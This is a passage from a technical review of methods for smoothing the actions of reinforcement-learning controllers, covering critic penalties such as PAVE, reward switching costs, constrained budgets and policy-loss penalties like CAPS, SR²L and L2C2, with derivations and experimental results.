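A motor command can take any value in a range, so in a given state Q is a curve or surface over the possible actions, and the best action a*(s) is the one where Q is highest. The question is how far a*(s) moves when the state changes slightly.

Take a single action and a single state variable. Write Q_a for the slope of Q in the action, Q_aa for its curvature in the action, and Q_as for the rate at which the slope changes with the state. At a peak inside the range, the slope is zero:

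Q_a(s, a*(s)) = 0

This holds at every state, so its total derivative with respect to s is also zero:

Q_as + Q_aa · da*/ds = 0, which gives da*/ds = −Q_as / Q_aa

The best action is sensitive to the state if the slope of Q with respect to the action changes quickly with the state, or if the peak of Q is flat. With several action and state variables, the same steps give a matrix of sensitivities equal to minus the inverse of the curvature matrix times the matrix of mixed derivatives. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound from this matrix. If the mixed derivatives have size at most M and Q curves downwards by at least μ in every direction, the Lipschitz constant of the best action is at most M/μ.

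In the tracking task, for example, a squared penalty gives Q(s, a) = −(c/2)(a − s)², where s is the gap to close and c is the curvature. The best action is a = s. Q_as and −Q_aa both equal c, so their ratio, the sensitivity of the best action to the state, is 1 for any c > 0. A flat peak (small c) therefore doesn't make the best action more sensitive to the state as long as the values are exact.

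If the critic's estimate has a small error of 0.02 sin(100s)·a, the error changes the value by at most 0.02, because actions lie between −1 and 1. The action with the highest estimated value then moves to s + 0.02 sin(100s)/c.

| Curvature c | Largest error in the best action | Largest sensitivity, M/μ | Largest loss of true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.0002 |
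| 0.1 | 0.2 | 21 | 0.002 |

The value error is the same in every row. With the flattest peak, this error moves the action by up to 0.2 in either direction as s changes by a few hundredths, and the agent loses at most 0.002 per choice.

Short time steps flatten the peak in the same way. Q is about V + δA, so both derivatives in the ratio are proportional to δ, and the true best action is no more sensitive than before. But a critic error that does not shrink with δ can shift the chosen action further, because the peak is flatter. Going from 5 decisions a second to 50 has the same effect as moving down one row of the table.

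### PAVE: keeping the peak sharp and its position steady

Lee and colleagues turned the bound into a training method called Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization (PAVE). It adds three penalties to the critic's ordinary loss and leaves the actor's updates unchanged.

The first penalty adds a little random noise ε to the state and charges the squared change in the slope:

‖∇_a Q(s + ε, a) − ∇_a Q(s, a)‖²

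For small noise, this is proportional on average to the squared size of the mixed derivatives, so it pushes M down in all directions of the state. The second penalty makes the same comparison between one state and the next on a recorded trajectory, with the action held fixed:

‖∇_a Q(s_{t+1}, a_t) − ∇_a Q(s_t, a_t)‖²

This also smooths over time, but unlike Thodoroff's method, it acts on the differences in Q between actions, which determine the action the policy chooses.

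A critic could satisfy both by making Q completely flat in the action, which would remove the peak. The third penalty prevents this. It draws a vector v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, and charges

max(0, vᵀHv + 1)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Q in the actions. The charge is zero once Q curves downwards by at least 1 as measured along v. It is a loose check. If Q has curvature −5 in one action and +1 in another, with no interaction between them, vᵀHv is −4 and there is no charge, although Q curves upwards in the second action.

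The first two penalties also act on signal as well as error. In the tracking example, the correct policy needs a mixed derivative equal to the curvature. If training reduced the mixed derivative to 0.8 while the third penalty held the curvature at 1, the best action would close only 80% of the gap.

### Results with TD3 and SAC

Lee and colleagues tested PAVE on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. Their main algorithm was TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics to reduce overestimation of values. They compared PAVE with three methods that penalise the actor's outputs: CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP. They also counted gradient flips. A gradient flip occurs when the direction in action space that increases Q fastest turns by more than 90 degrees from one step to the next.

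| Task | Return: TD3 | Return: with PAVE | Smoothness score: TD3 | Smoothness score: with PAVE | Best score of the actor penalties | Gradient flips: TD3 | Gradient flips: with PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 228 | 265 | 1.81 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 18.4% | 3.3% |
| Pendulum | −169 | −168 | 1.59 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 25.4% | 2.3% |
| Reacher | −3.55 | −4.02 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
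| Ant | 4,299 | 4,649 | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 35.5% | 33.3% |
| Hopper | 3,056 | 3,305 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 1.64 | 16.5% | 7.3% |
| Walker | 4,834 | 5,563 | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.37 | 9.0% | 1.4% |

PAVE's actions were the smoothest on all six tasks, and its return fell only on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. On Ant, PAVE hardly reduced the flips and made the actions only 13% smoother. Grad-CAPS was almost as smooth on Ant and had a much higher return, 5,538. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CAPS had the highest return, 3,609, but its actions were twice as rough as PAVE's. Flip rates are suggestive evidence at best, because the gradient is zero at a peak of the value function. If the actor's action is very close to the peak, the small remaining gradient can reverse direction without moving the action much.

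With SAC, PAVE was the smoothest method only on LunarLander and the pendulum. ASAP had lower, and so smoother, scores than PAVE on Ant (1.40 against 1.60, with the same return), on the two-legged Walker (0.56 against 0.58) and on Hopper (0.40 against 0.56). On Hopper, though, ASAP's return was also lower, at 3,077 against PAVE's 3,489. On Reacher, PAVE's score of 0.052 was barely better than plain SAC's 0.053, and all three actor penalties scored better than PAVE.

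An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gave conflicting results. Lee and colleagues first added the penalties to TD3 one after another. On Walker, the smoothness score fell from 1.99 to 1.84, 1.50 and finally 1.27. They then ran every combination on Walker, on different hardware:

| Penalties | Without curvature penalty | With curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.65 |
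| Noise | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| Next state | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Both | 2.10 | 1.48 |

In this second experiment, the two slope penalties together made the actions rougher unless the curvature penalty was present. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that lowering M is not enough if μ falls too. But in the first experiment, the same pair without the curvature penalty improved the score from 1.99 to 1.50. Some of these differences are probably noise, given five runs and standard deviations around 0.2. The safest conclusion from the two tables is that the full method did best both times.

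Other ways of restraining the critic did worse. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a network's layers can amplify their input, gave a smoothness score of 0.00 on Walker but a return of only 14. Penalising the size of the critic's slope, rather than how much the slope changes, made actions on LunarLander less smooth than with plain TD3. Adding CAPS to PAVE on LunarLander changed almost nothing (0.543 against 0.541), so at least on that task, the actor needed no separate penalty once PAVE had constrained the critic.

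PAVE slows training. On LunarLander, it reduced the speed from 35.6 to 25.0 steps per second, and runs on the six tasks took 0.99 to 1.38 times as long to converge. It adds no computation after training because the actor is unchanged.

### How much the formula explains

The formula holds only at a peak that lies inside the range of actions and curves downwards in every direction. Lee and colleagues checked the curvature at the actions their policies took. With ordinary TD3 critics, Q curved downwards in every direction in only 14% to 47% of visited states, except on Reacher, where it always did. PAVE raised this to between 64% and 100%. Wherever Q curved upwards, the actor was not at an interior peak, because a smooth surface cannot curve upwards at such a peak. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the bound as a motivation for the penalties, not as a guarantee.

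They also expected actions to reach their limits only rarely, but *POISE* (2026), a follow-up that retrained all these methods, reports that with ordinary TD3, between 24% and 32% of actions were within 5% of a limit on four of the six tasks. The derivation requires the slope of Q to be zero, which need not be true at a limit. The bound therefore does not apply to bang-bang solutions, where the best action jumps from one limit to the other.

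The formula also does not cover a surface with several peaks. Suppose Q has two sharp peaks of almost equal height, at actions −0.5 and 0.5. Each peak barely moves when the state changes, so the formula gives a low sensitivity at both. But a small error can change which peak is higher, and the best action then jumps by 1. The small difference in height between the peaks has the same effect as a small action gap between two listed actions. *POISE* plots ordinary critics on Hopper and shows several ridges, with the highest point jumping between them from step to step.

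*POISE* tested for all the conditions together (downward curvature, an interior peak, and the same peak before and after the step) and found that ordinary critics met them in at most 25% of states on five tasks. On Walker, they held in only 2 of 1,000 states, both with and without PAVE. Yet in the same experiments PAVE improved the smoothness score on Walker from 1.82 to 1.49. Lower sensitivity at well-behaved peaks cannot explain this improvement, because there were hardly any such peaks. A plausible explanation is that PAVE reduced the number of competing peaks.

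The formula is also a poor predictor of which steps have large changes of action. Across 150 critics trained with TD3 and the earlier methods, the change in slope alone had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the change in the executed action. Dividing by the curvature, as the formula requires, lowered the correlation to 0.60. One reason is that the actor does not closely follow the critic's highest point. On Hopper, the correlation between the executed action and the highest point of an ordinary critic was 0.62.

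Changing the critic gives better evidence that curvature matters. *POISE* replaces PAVE's three penalties with one. For a single action, the penalty is u²/B, where u is the change in slope from one state to the next and B is the downward curvature. Half of this penalty is approximately the value an agent would lose by keeping its previous best action for one more step. In the quadratic example, if the best action moves by d, the slope changes by cd and the loss is cd²/2. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the change in slope or by increasing the curvature. When the experimenters prevented training from lowering it through curvature, smoothness stayed near the level of plain TD3 on all three tasks they tested.

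With both routes open, the new penalty reduced TD3's smoothness score by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. The return rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper. The weights were chosen for each task on the same runs that produced these figures. A single rule for setting the weight, fixed beforehand on other runs, gave a similar gain in smoothness (a factor of 6.2) but reduced the return on Hopper by 26%.

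PAVE did less well in this comparison than in the original one. It was the smoothest of the four earlier methods on three tasks instead of six, and its return on Hopper was 2,840, against 3,595 for plain TD3. It was also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. When the experimenters multiplied the LunarLander rewards by 10, PAVE's smoothness score rose from 0.70 to 1.37, probably because PAVE requires a fixed curvature of 1, which is easy to meet when all the values are ten times larger.

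Critic penalties helped less with SAC, where the new method gave an average 2.3-fold reduction and PAVE a 1.3-fold reduction. SAC trains its actor towards a distribution of actions weighted by their values, and the mean of that distribution moves gradually when one peak overtakes another. A TD3 actor follows the gradient of a single critic, so it is more prone to jumps.

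## Charging for changes of action in the reward

PAVE and *POISE* change what the critic learns and leave the reward alone. A simpler and more common approach is to subtract a charge from the reward when the action changes, so that a steady sequence earns a higher return than a jumpy one. For motor commands, the charge is usually the squared change:

r′_t = r_t − λ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

The term ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² adds up the squared changes of all the commands, and the weight λ sets the price. For agents that choose from a list of actions, the natural version is a fixed switching cost c:

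r′_t = r_t − c if a_t ≠ a_{t−1}, and r_t otherwise

The squared charge favours gradual changes, while the fixed charge favours infrequent ones. With λ = 1, moving a command from 0 to 1 in a single step incurs a squared charge of 1, but moving it in ten equal steps incurs 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Under the fixed charge, the ten steps incur ten times the charge of the single jump.

The squared penalty is also much larger for fast oscillation than for slow. At 50 decisions a second, a command that oscillates at 25 Hz incurs about 500 times the penalty of one that oscillates at 1 Hz with the same amplitude.

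Designers of walking robots mostly use the squared form. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which applies soft actor-critic to legged robots, it is one of many reward terms, alongside those for joint acceleration, sliding feet and unwanted contacts. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces the penalty with a bonus of exp(−|change|/σ) for each joint, averaged separately over the legs and the arm. A joint whose command stays the same receives the full bonus, a change of σ leaves 37% of it, and a change of 3σ leaves 5%. Larger changes reduce the reward by almost nothing more, so for big changes the bonus works like a fixed penalty for switching. Because the bonus is never negative, a robot cannot gain by falling over early to escape penalties for changing its action.

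### Why the agent needs its previous action as an input

The policy needs the previous action as an input to distinguish repeating an action from changing it, and the critic needs it to predict the penalty. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) supply the previous action to both networks in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*. A penalty on the second difference, a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}, strictly requires the previous two actions.

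Suppose an agent in the heater example chooses each heater half the time, loses 0.1 reward per switch and does not observe its previous action. Whichever heater it picks, there is an even chance that the other was on before, so the expected penalty is 0.05 for both and gives the agent no reason to prefer either one. An agent that observes its previous action could learn that only switching incurs the 0.1 penalty.

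If the agent without memory chooses A 60% of the time, the expected charge is 0.04 for A and 0.06 for B. Training then pushes it towards A until it never uses B. This ends the switching, but the agent has learned to always use A, when the charge was meant to teach it to keep using whichever heater is on. Always using A is a problem if B is sometimes better. The charge also adds noise to the critic's training targets, which can differ by 0.1 for what looks like the same state and action.

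### How a switching cost produces hysteresis

Suppose the reward is reduced by 0.1 each time the agent switches heaters, and the agent is using A when B becomes better by 0.02 per step, with n steps left. Switching adds 0.02n to the total reward and subtracts 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if more than five steps remain. The same is true for an agent that is using B when A becomes better. If the total gain is less than the charge, the best choice is whichever heater is already on, a dependence on history called hysteresis.

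The effect of the charge depends on how long the new action's advantage lasts. In a task with no fixed end and a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent advantage of 0.02 per step is worth 2 in total, so a charge of 0.1 hardly matters. An advantage that lasts only five steps must exceed 0.04 per step to make up for the two charges for switching there and back. The charge therefore mainly suppresses responses to brief changes. An optimal agent never gives up more than 0.1 of task return to avoid one switch.

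The switching penalty also makes the agent less sensitive to errors in the critic. The agent described earlier chose 50 times a second between two actions whose values differed by 0.02, and errors in its estimates made it pick the worse one 44% of the time. If each switch carries a penalty of 0.1, and the critic's values assume that the agent uses the better action from the next step on, leaving the better action for one step reduces the return by 0.02 plus two penalties, or 0.22. With the same errors, the agent leaves the better action on 6% of the steps at which it could. Going back to the better action immediately, rather than one step later, still gains only 0.02, because the agent incurs the penalty for switching back in either case.

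| | Without charge | With charge of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the better action | 44% | 6% |
| Chance of returning from the worse action | 56% | 56% |
| Changes of action per second | 25 | 5 |
| Task reward lost per second | 0.44 | 0.10 |

So when switching comes from errors, a charge can raise the return on the original task as well as steady the actions.

### Deliberation cost: a charge for changing option

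Harb and colleagues applied a penalty for switching to options, which are sub-policies that tend to shrink to single steps during training. They justified the penalty on the grounds that choosing a new option takes computation, while continuing with the current one takes almost none. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average charge per step is (1 − γκ)η, where η is the deliberation cost. With γ = 0.99, the charge per step is η for an option that always stops after one step and 0.109η for one that continues 90% of the time.

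The charge enters the training rule for termination as a margin added to the advantage:

∂J/∂θ = −γ E[ ∂β(s)/∂θ · (A(s, o) + η) ]

In the earlier example of two options worth 10 and 9.9, the advantages were 0.005 and −0.095. A deliberation cost of 0.05 changes the two bracketed terms to 0.055 and −0.045, which gives a clear signal to prolong the better option and still shortens the worse one. A cost of 0.1 makes both terms positive, so training prolongs the worse option too.

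Harb and colleagues tested several penalties for stopping on four Atari games. One version of the agent counted only the immediate penalty, while the other also counted future penalties, discounted like rewards.

| Charge | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| Immediate only, η = 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| Immediate only, η = 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
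| With future charges, η = 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| With future charges, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |

The options lasted longer as the cost rose. On Amidar, a maze game, they ended mostly at intersections, where the agent has a choice of direction. The effect on scores is less clear. With future charges included, the Asterix score fell from 8,700 to 2,450 when η rose from 0.025 to 0.03. This drop probably reflects variation between training runs more than the cost. Harb and colleagues point out that games with larger rewards need a larger η for the same effect.

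### Setting a budget instead of a price

An engineer often knows how fast a motor can safely change its command but has no idea what a unit of change should cost in reward. A constrained formulation lets the engineer set the limit directly:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J is the expected return on the task, J_C is the expected discounted total of action changes, and d is the budget. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to solve such problems, which turns the weight λ into a Lagrange multiplier that training adjusts:

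max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, write the basic update as

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

With a budget of 2 and a learning rate α of 0.01, λ rises by 0.03 when the policy uses 5 and falls by 0.01 when it uses 1. When training settles, either the policy uses exactly its budget or λ is zero because the policy stays within the budget without a penalty.

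Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, used this approach for an aircraft controller that keeps learning in flight. They derived the limit on action changes from how fast the actuators can move. They put the penalty in the policy's objective instead of the reward, and a multiplier raised it when the controller exceeded the limit. In simulation, the controller was smoother than the baseline and tracked the target angle better. However, they assumed noiseless sensors, and noise is a major cause of oscillation on real aircraft. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) includes the rate of action change among several limits for a simulated four-legged robot.

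A multiplier can oscillate too. Ding and colleagues explain that it adapts more slowly than the policy, so usage tends to swing above and below the limit during training. They reduce this by adding a term to the multiplier's update that responds to how fast usage is changing. Their limits were on the position, speed and torque of joints, but the multiplier works the same way for action changes. A slow multiplier also leaves the policy over the limit for longer, as *ECO* (2026) found with an energy limit for a walking humanoid.

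Panchal and colleagues avoid the multiplier. Their method, DeCap, reduces the value of all future rewards when a joint's command changes at close to the maximum allowed rate, which is 5 radians per second for the arms and 20 for the legs and waist. The reduction starts at 70% of the limit, and an arm command that changes at 85% of its limit cuts all later rewards by 37.5%. Because the penalty is a fraction of future reward, it keeps its relative strength if the designer multiplies every reward by ten. The method requires future rewards to be positive, because otherwise losing them would benefit the agent.

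Simulation experiments compared DeCap with two smoothness penalties and with CaT, an earlier method that also reduces future rewards. In these experiments, CaT applied the looser leg limits to the whole body.

| Method | Action rate, upper body | Action rate, lower body | Return for following speed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on first difference | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.0 |
| Charge on first and second differences | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.0 |
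| CaT, same limits for all joints | 1.63 | 6.70 | 34.2 |
| DeCap, separate limits | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.0 |

On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the upper-body action rate was 0.10 with DeCap and 0.25 with the stronger penalty, while the lower-body rate was nearly the same (1.03 and 1.04). When the robot held a 1.2 kg weight, an operator had to step in to keep the baseline stable but never had to with DeCap.

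Separate limits for arms and legs probably explain more of this gain than the use of constraints. CaT, which applied the same limits everywhere, did no better overall than the stronger penalty. A reward can also weight parts of the body separately, as the lunar robot's does, but Panchal and colleagues did not test such a reward. Constraints also still need tuning. When Panchal and colleagues started the reduction at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training collapsed and the return fell to 27.5.

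### Smoothness in the reward, in the policy loss or nowhere

*Athena-WBC* contains the most direct comparison between putting a smoothness term in the reward and putting it in the policy's loss. A simulated 80 kg humanoid must copy recorded human movements. The baseline's reward penalises changes in action and torque, as well as high torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. Three other versions remove all these penalties, and two of them add a penalty to the policy's loss instead. CAPS penalises differences between the policy's outputs at consecutive steps, and Grad-CAPS penalises changes in those differences.

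The experimenters tested all four policies on ten hours of ordinary movements and on 227 harder clips not used in training. The position error is the average distance between the robot's body parts and their targets.

| Smoothness term | Success, ordinary | Success, hard | Position error, ordinary | Position error, hard | Action rate | Action jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 98.2% | 91.8% | 68.3 mm | 70.4 mm | 0.54 | 0.49 |
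| None | 99.5% | 95.3% | 66.2 mm | 66.7 mm | 1.46 | 2.01 |
| CAPS, in the loss | 98.8% | 93.3% | 65.2 mm | 66.6 mm | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Grad-CAPS, in the loss | 99.0% | 93.4% | 66.6 mm | 69.2 mm | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Removing the penalties raised success on the hard clips by 3.5 percentage points, or about eight clips, but nearly tripled the action rate. Grad-CAPS was almost as smooth as the baseline and kept a little under half of the gain in success.

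The experimenters also measured the high-frequency ratio, the share of action variation between 8 and 25 Hz, on 4,319 clips. Without smoothing, this share was higher than the baseline's on 4,309 clips, so the jitter was not limited to a few violent movements. Grad-CAPS had a lower share than the baseline on 3,441 clips (80%), while CAPS did on only 584 (14%). The share averaged 0.007 for Grad-CAPS, 0.009 for the baseline and 0.011 for CAPS.

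One possible reason for the better tracking is that a penalty in the reward applies to the actions the agent executes, including the random variation it adds to explore. The loss penalty in *Athena-WBC* applies to the policy's average output, so it does not penalise exploration. But the other three versions also dropped the effort penalties, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalising action changes in the reward. Effort penalties discourage the forceful movements needed to track hard clips and could account for much of the difference. The table also includes only one setting of the reward weights, and a policy trained with a smaller penalty on action changes might have tracked as well as the one trained with Grad-CAPS.

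Without the reward penalties, some movements showed a slow sway that stronger CAPS or Grad-CAPS penalties did not remove. A slow sway changes the action very little from one step to the next, so a reward penalty on action changes would probably not remove it either. The effort penalties may have suppressed it in the baseline. The experiments include no systematic tests on a real robot.

### Objections to charging in the reward

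Many researchers regard these charges as unreliable. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, leave them out of their experiments on the grounds that they depend heavily on the other reward terms and "rarely yield sufficient results". The charges do depend on the scale of those terms, since multiplying the task reward by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. They also depend on the control rate. Moving a command steadily from 0 to 1 over a second incurs a total charge of 0.02λ at 50 decisions a second and 0.002λ at 500. If the task reward per step stays the same, the task reward per second is also ten times larger at the higher rate, so the charge becomes 100 times smaller relative to it.

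The claim about results is harder to defend. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* reports that a large penalty on action changes can produce smooth policies, and that policies trained with a Lipschitz constraint were consistently less smooth than those from the other methods. In Panchal and colleagues' experiments, adding a second-difference term to the penalty cut the upper-body action rate by more than half and reduced return by 8%. In *Athena-WBC*, the reward-based version had the lowest action rate of the four versions.

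Panchal and colleagues also argue that a fixed-weight penalty on changes of action fails on difficult ground, where the rewards for following commands outweigh it. Their measurements support this only weakly. From carpet to gravel, the torso's angular speed rose from 0.34 to 0.58 radians per second with the penalty and from 0.32 to 0.49 with DeCap, but the standard deviations on gravel were 0.37 and 0.26.

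More seriously, the penalty can stop an agent from learning the task at all. An untrained agent explores by adding random noise to its actions. If the noise is independent at each step with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared change is 0.5 per command. For a robot with 12 commands, the resulting penalty is 0.12 per step at λ = 0.02 and 12 per step at λ = 2, and the quickest way to avoid it is to stop exploring. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0 on a flying robot. Only the agent with the smallest weight learned the task, and its training later became unstable.

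The same study found a simple remedy, which is to penalise only changes above a threshold. The agent then learned the task at all three weights. Lower thresholds gave smoother actions with little effect on the task reward. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) instead adjusts the penalty weights during training, raising them as the robot nears its limits and lowering them when it is safely inside them. With this method, a real four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling.

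Sparse rewards make the problem worse. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the penalties for changing action add up to 0.2 over a 200-step episode of exploration. Exploring is then worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than 20% of the time, and an untrained agent rarely does. Seyde and colleagues' Gaussian policies failed in this way, learning to do almost nothing under a penalty on large actions.

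Leaving out the penalty also has a drawback, since the policy's motion can be less smooth. In *SmoothVLA* (2026), a version of the robot policy OpenVLA fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with sparse rewards had an average jerk of 0.402, against 0.374 for a version fine-tuned on demonstrations.

*Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) avoids the conflict by reversing the constraint. The agent minimises the penalty on its actions subject to a minimum success rate. Standing still does not meet this constraint, and the multiplier increases the weight on the task while the agent is below the required rate. The designer still has to choose that rate, and one that the agent cannot reach would leave the penalty with almost no influence.

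## Penalising differences between the policy's own outputs

A designer can also leave the reward alone and put the smoothness penalty in the loss that trains the policy, as two of the controllers in *Athena-WBC* did. Training then minimises

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ‖π_θ(s_t) − π_θ(s_{t+1})‖²

L_RL is the algorithm's usual policy loss, and s_t and s_{t+1} are consecutive states from recorded experience. Both outputs in the new term come from the policy network, so the gradient gives the exact effect of each parameter on the penalty.

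### A shorter route to the policy

A penalty in the reward affects the policy indirectly. The agent changes its action, receives a lower reward, and has to learn from many such cases how much the changes reduce its return. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic learns this first, and the actor then follows the gradient of the critic's estimate. Mysore and colleagues, whose 2020 method CAPS is the model for most later ones, cited evidence that these estimates can be so misleading that maximising them makes a policy worse. They concluded that if a designer can define a desired behaviour in terms of the policy's outputs, it is better to optimise those outputs directly.

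In the tracking task, where the state s is the gap to close, a policy a = ks with k = 2 outputs 1 and 0.8 for consecutive gaps of 0.5 and 0.4. The penalty is the squared difference, (0.1k)² = 0.04, and its derivative with respect to k is 0.02k = 0.04. The derivative is positive, so lowering k reduces the penalty. Calculating it requires only the policy and this pair of states, so the critic's errors affect only the rest of the loss.

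The weight λ still depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose the critic's values are fixed at Q = −(c/2)(a − s)², and the average squared change in the gap from one step to the next is a quarter of the average squared gap. The value of k that minimises the whole loss is then

k = 1 / (1 + λ/(2c))

When λ and c are both 1, the policy closes two thirds of each gap instead of all of it. If the designer multiplies the rewards by ten, c becomes 10 and the policy closes 95% of each gap.

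Unlike a penalty in the reward, the loss penalty takes the two recorded states as given, so it cannot teach a driving policy to brake early to avoid braking hard later. It also doesn't produce hysteresis unless the policy observes its previous action. For agents that choose from a list of actions, penalising differences in probability can even make the actions less consistent. A policy that always gives two actions equal probability receives no penalty, but sampling from it changes the action on half of all steps. The experiments below all use continuous motor commands.

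### CAPS

CAPS stands for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. It has two penalties. The temporal penalty is the distance between the policy's outputs for consecutive states:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

The spatial penalty adds random noise to the state and measures how far the output moves:

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖, with s̄_t drawn from a normal distribution around s_t

The designer sets the width of that distribution to the expected sensor error. If an angle sensor is accurate to about 0.01 radians, the penalty discourages different commands for angles of 0.50 and 0.51. The critic learns as before, but each policy update runs the policy on the current state, the next state and the noisy copy, and maximises J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S, where J is the algorithm's usual objective.

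Mysore and colleagues first tested CAPS on the tracking task, where a TD3 agent learned a response close to the ideal a = s instead of a nearly two-valued one. They then tested it on four simulated tasks with four algorithms each, training 11 agents per combination. CAPS made the actions smoother in all 16 combinations. With TD3 on the pendulum, the smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell from 0.044 to 0.006, while the return fell from −153 to −173. With PPO on the four-legged Ant, the score fell from 0.0061 to 0.0016 and the return rose from 3,735 to 4,257. Mysore and colleagues saw the most room for improvement where the controller acted much faster than the machine could respond, as on the pendulum. One would expect this, because the action gap shrinks at high decision rates.

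### The drone test

The real-world test used a quadrotor drone whose controller has to match the rotation rates a pilot requests. Neuroflight, the earlier learned controller, relied on an elaborate reward to keep its commands smooth. Mysore and colleagues kept its algorithm (PPO) and network but reduced the reward to tracking error and a minimum thrust. The table also includes a PID controller, the standard non-learning type, and versions of CAPS with only one penalty.

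| Controller | Tracking error in flight (deg/s) | Current (A) | Smoothness score × 1,000, simulation | Smoothness score × 1,000, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| Both (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS used almost 80% less power than Neuroflight. Most of this saving came from cutting waste, since the PID controller matched Neuroflight's accuracy while drawing only 8.07 A. The further reduction to 4.86 A came with nearly twice the tracking error, though Mysore and colleagues considered an error under 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight.

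The two penalties worked better together. With the temporal penalty alone, the commands were about 20 times rougher in flight than in simulation, compared with 8 times for CAPS. The spatial penalty alone gave the worst tracking.

The comparison with Neuroflight does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the reward changed along with the loss. Mysore and colleagues did not fly plain PPO with the simple reward, which they considered unlikely to be safe. In simulation, CAPS tracked about as well as plain PPO while using much smaller and steadier motor commands. All ten CAPS controllers they trained could fly, but only a handful of Neuroflight's could.

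### SR²L: searching for the worst perturbation

Random noise can easily miss the direction in which a policy is most sensitive. At about the same time as CAPS, Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, proposed a method called SR²L that looks for that direction. For a deterministic policy, the penalty is

R = E_s [ max ‖π(s̃) − π(s)‖² ], over all s̃ within a distance ε of s

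Suppose a state has 100 variables and the policy is a = 10s₁, so only the first variable affects the action. A random perturbation of length ε has an average squared component of ε²/100 along that variable, which gives an average penalty of ε². The worst perturbation of the same length lies entirely along that variable and gives a penalty of 100ε².

To find the worst perturbation, SR²L starts from a random one and takes ten steps in whichever direction most increases the difference in output. If a step goes further than ε from the original state s, the method pulls it back. The start has to be random because the squared difference and its slope are both zero at s. If the policy outputs probabilities, the penalty measures the difference between the two action distributions instead. For very small ε, the penalty depends only on the policy's gradient at s. LCP, a method that *DAMP* (2026) uses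 to train a walking humanoid, penalises the gradient of the action's log-probability directly.

Shen and colleagues added the penalty to TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and to DDPG. On four simulated robots, policies trained with the penalty had a higher average return than those trained without it, and their return fell more slowly when random or worst-case noise corrupted their input. The experiments did not measure how much actions changed, so they support robustness to noise more than smooth motion. Mysore and colleagues could not obtain the code needed to compare the methods, but they expected SR²L to behave like their own spatial penalty, which had done poorly on the drone when used alone.

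Another version of SR²L penalises the critic for changes in Q(s, a) under the worst perturbation. Unlike PAVE's later penalty on the slope of Q, this penalty also acts on changes that are the same for all actions.

### L2C2: a neighbourhood that follows the motion

Kobayashi (2022) argued in *L2C2* that CAPS smooths too much, because its temporal penalty ties each action to the next and so pulls the whole trajectory towards a constant output. In tests with noisy observations, CAPS lowered the return on all four simulated tasks. On Ant, the return fell from 2,724 without a penalty to 911 with CAPS, and the change in action per step fell from 0.635 to 0.002. The tests used the penalty weights from CAPS's published code, and Kobayashi accepts that tuning them for each task might have prevented this.

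L2C2, short for locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, sets the size of the neighbourhood from the robot's own motion. It compares the policy at s with the policy at

s̃ = s + u·(s′ − s)

where s′ is the next state and u contains a separate random number between −1 and 1 for each state variable. If a joint angle moves from 1.0 to 1.1 while its speed drops from 5 to 4, the neighbourhood covers angles from 0.9 to 1.1 and speeds from 4 to 6. The designer does not need to know the natural scale of each variable.

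The weight on the penalty decreases with distance from s:

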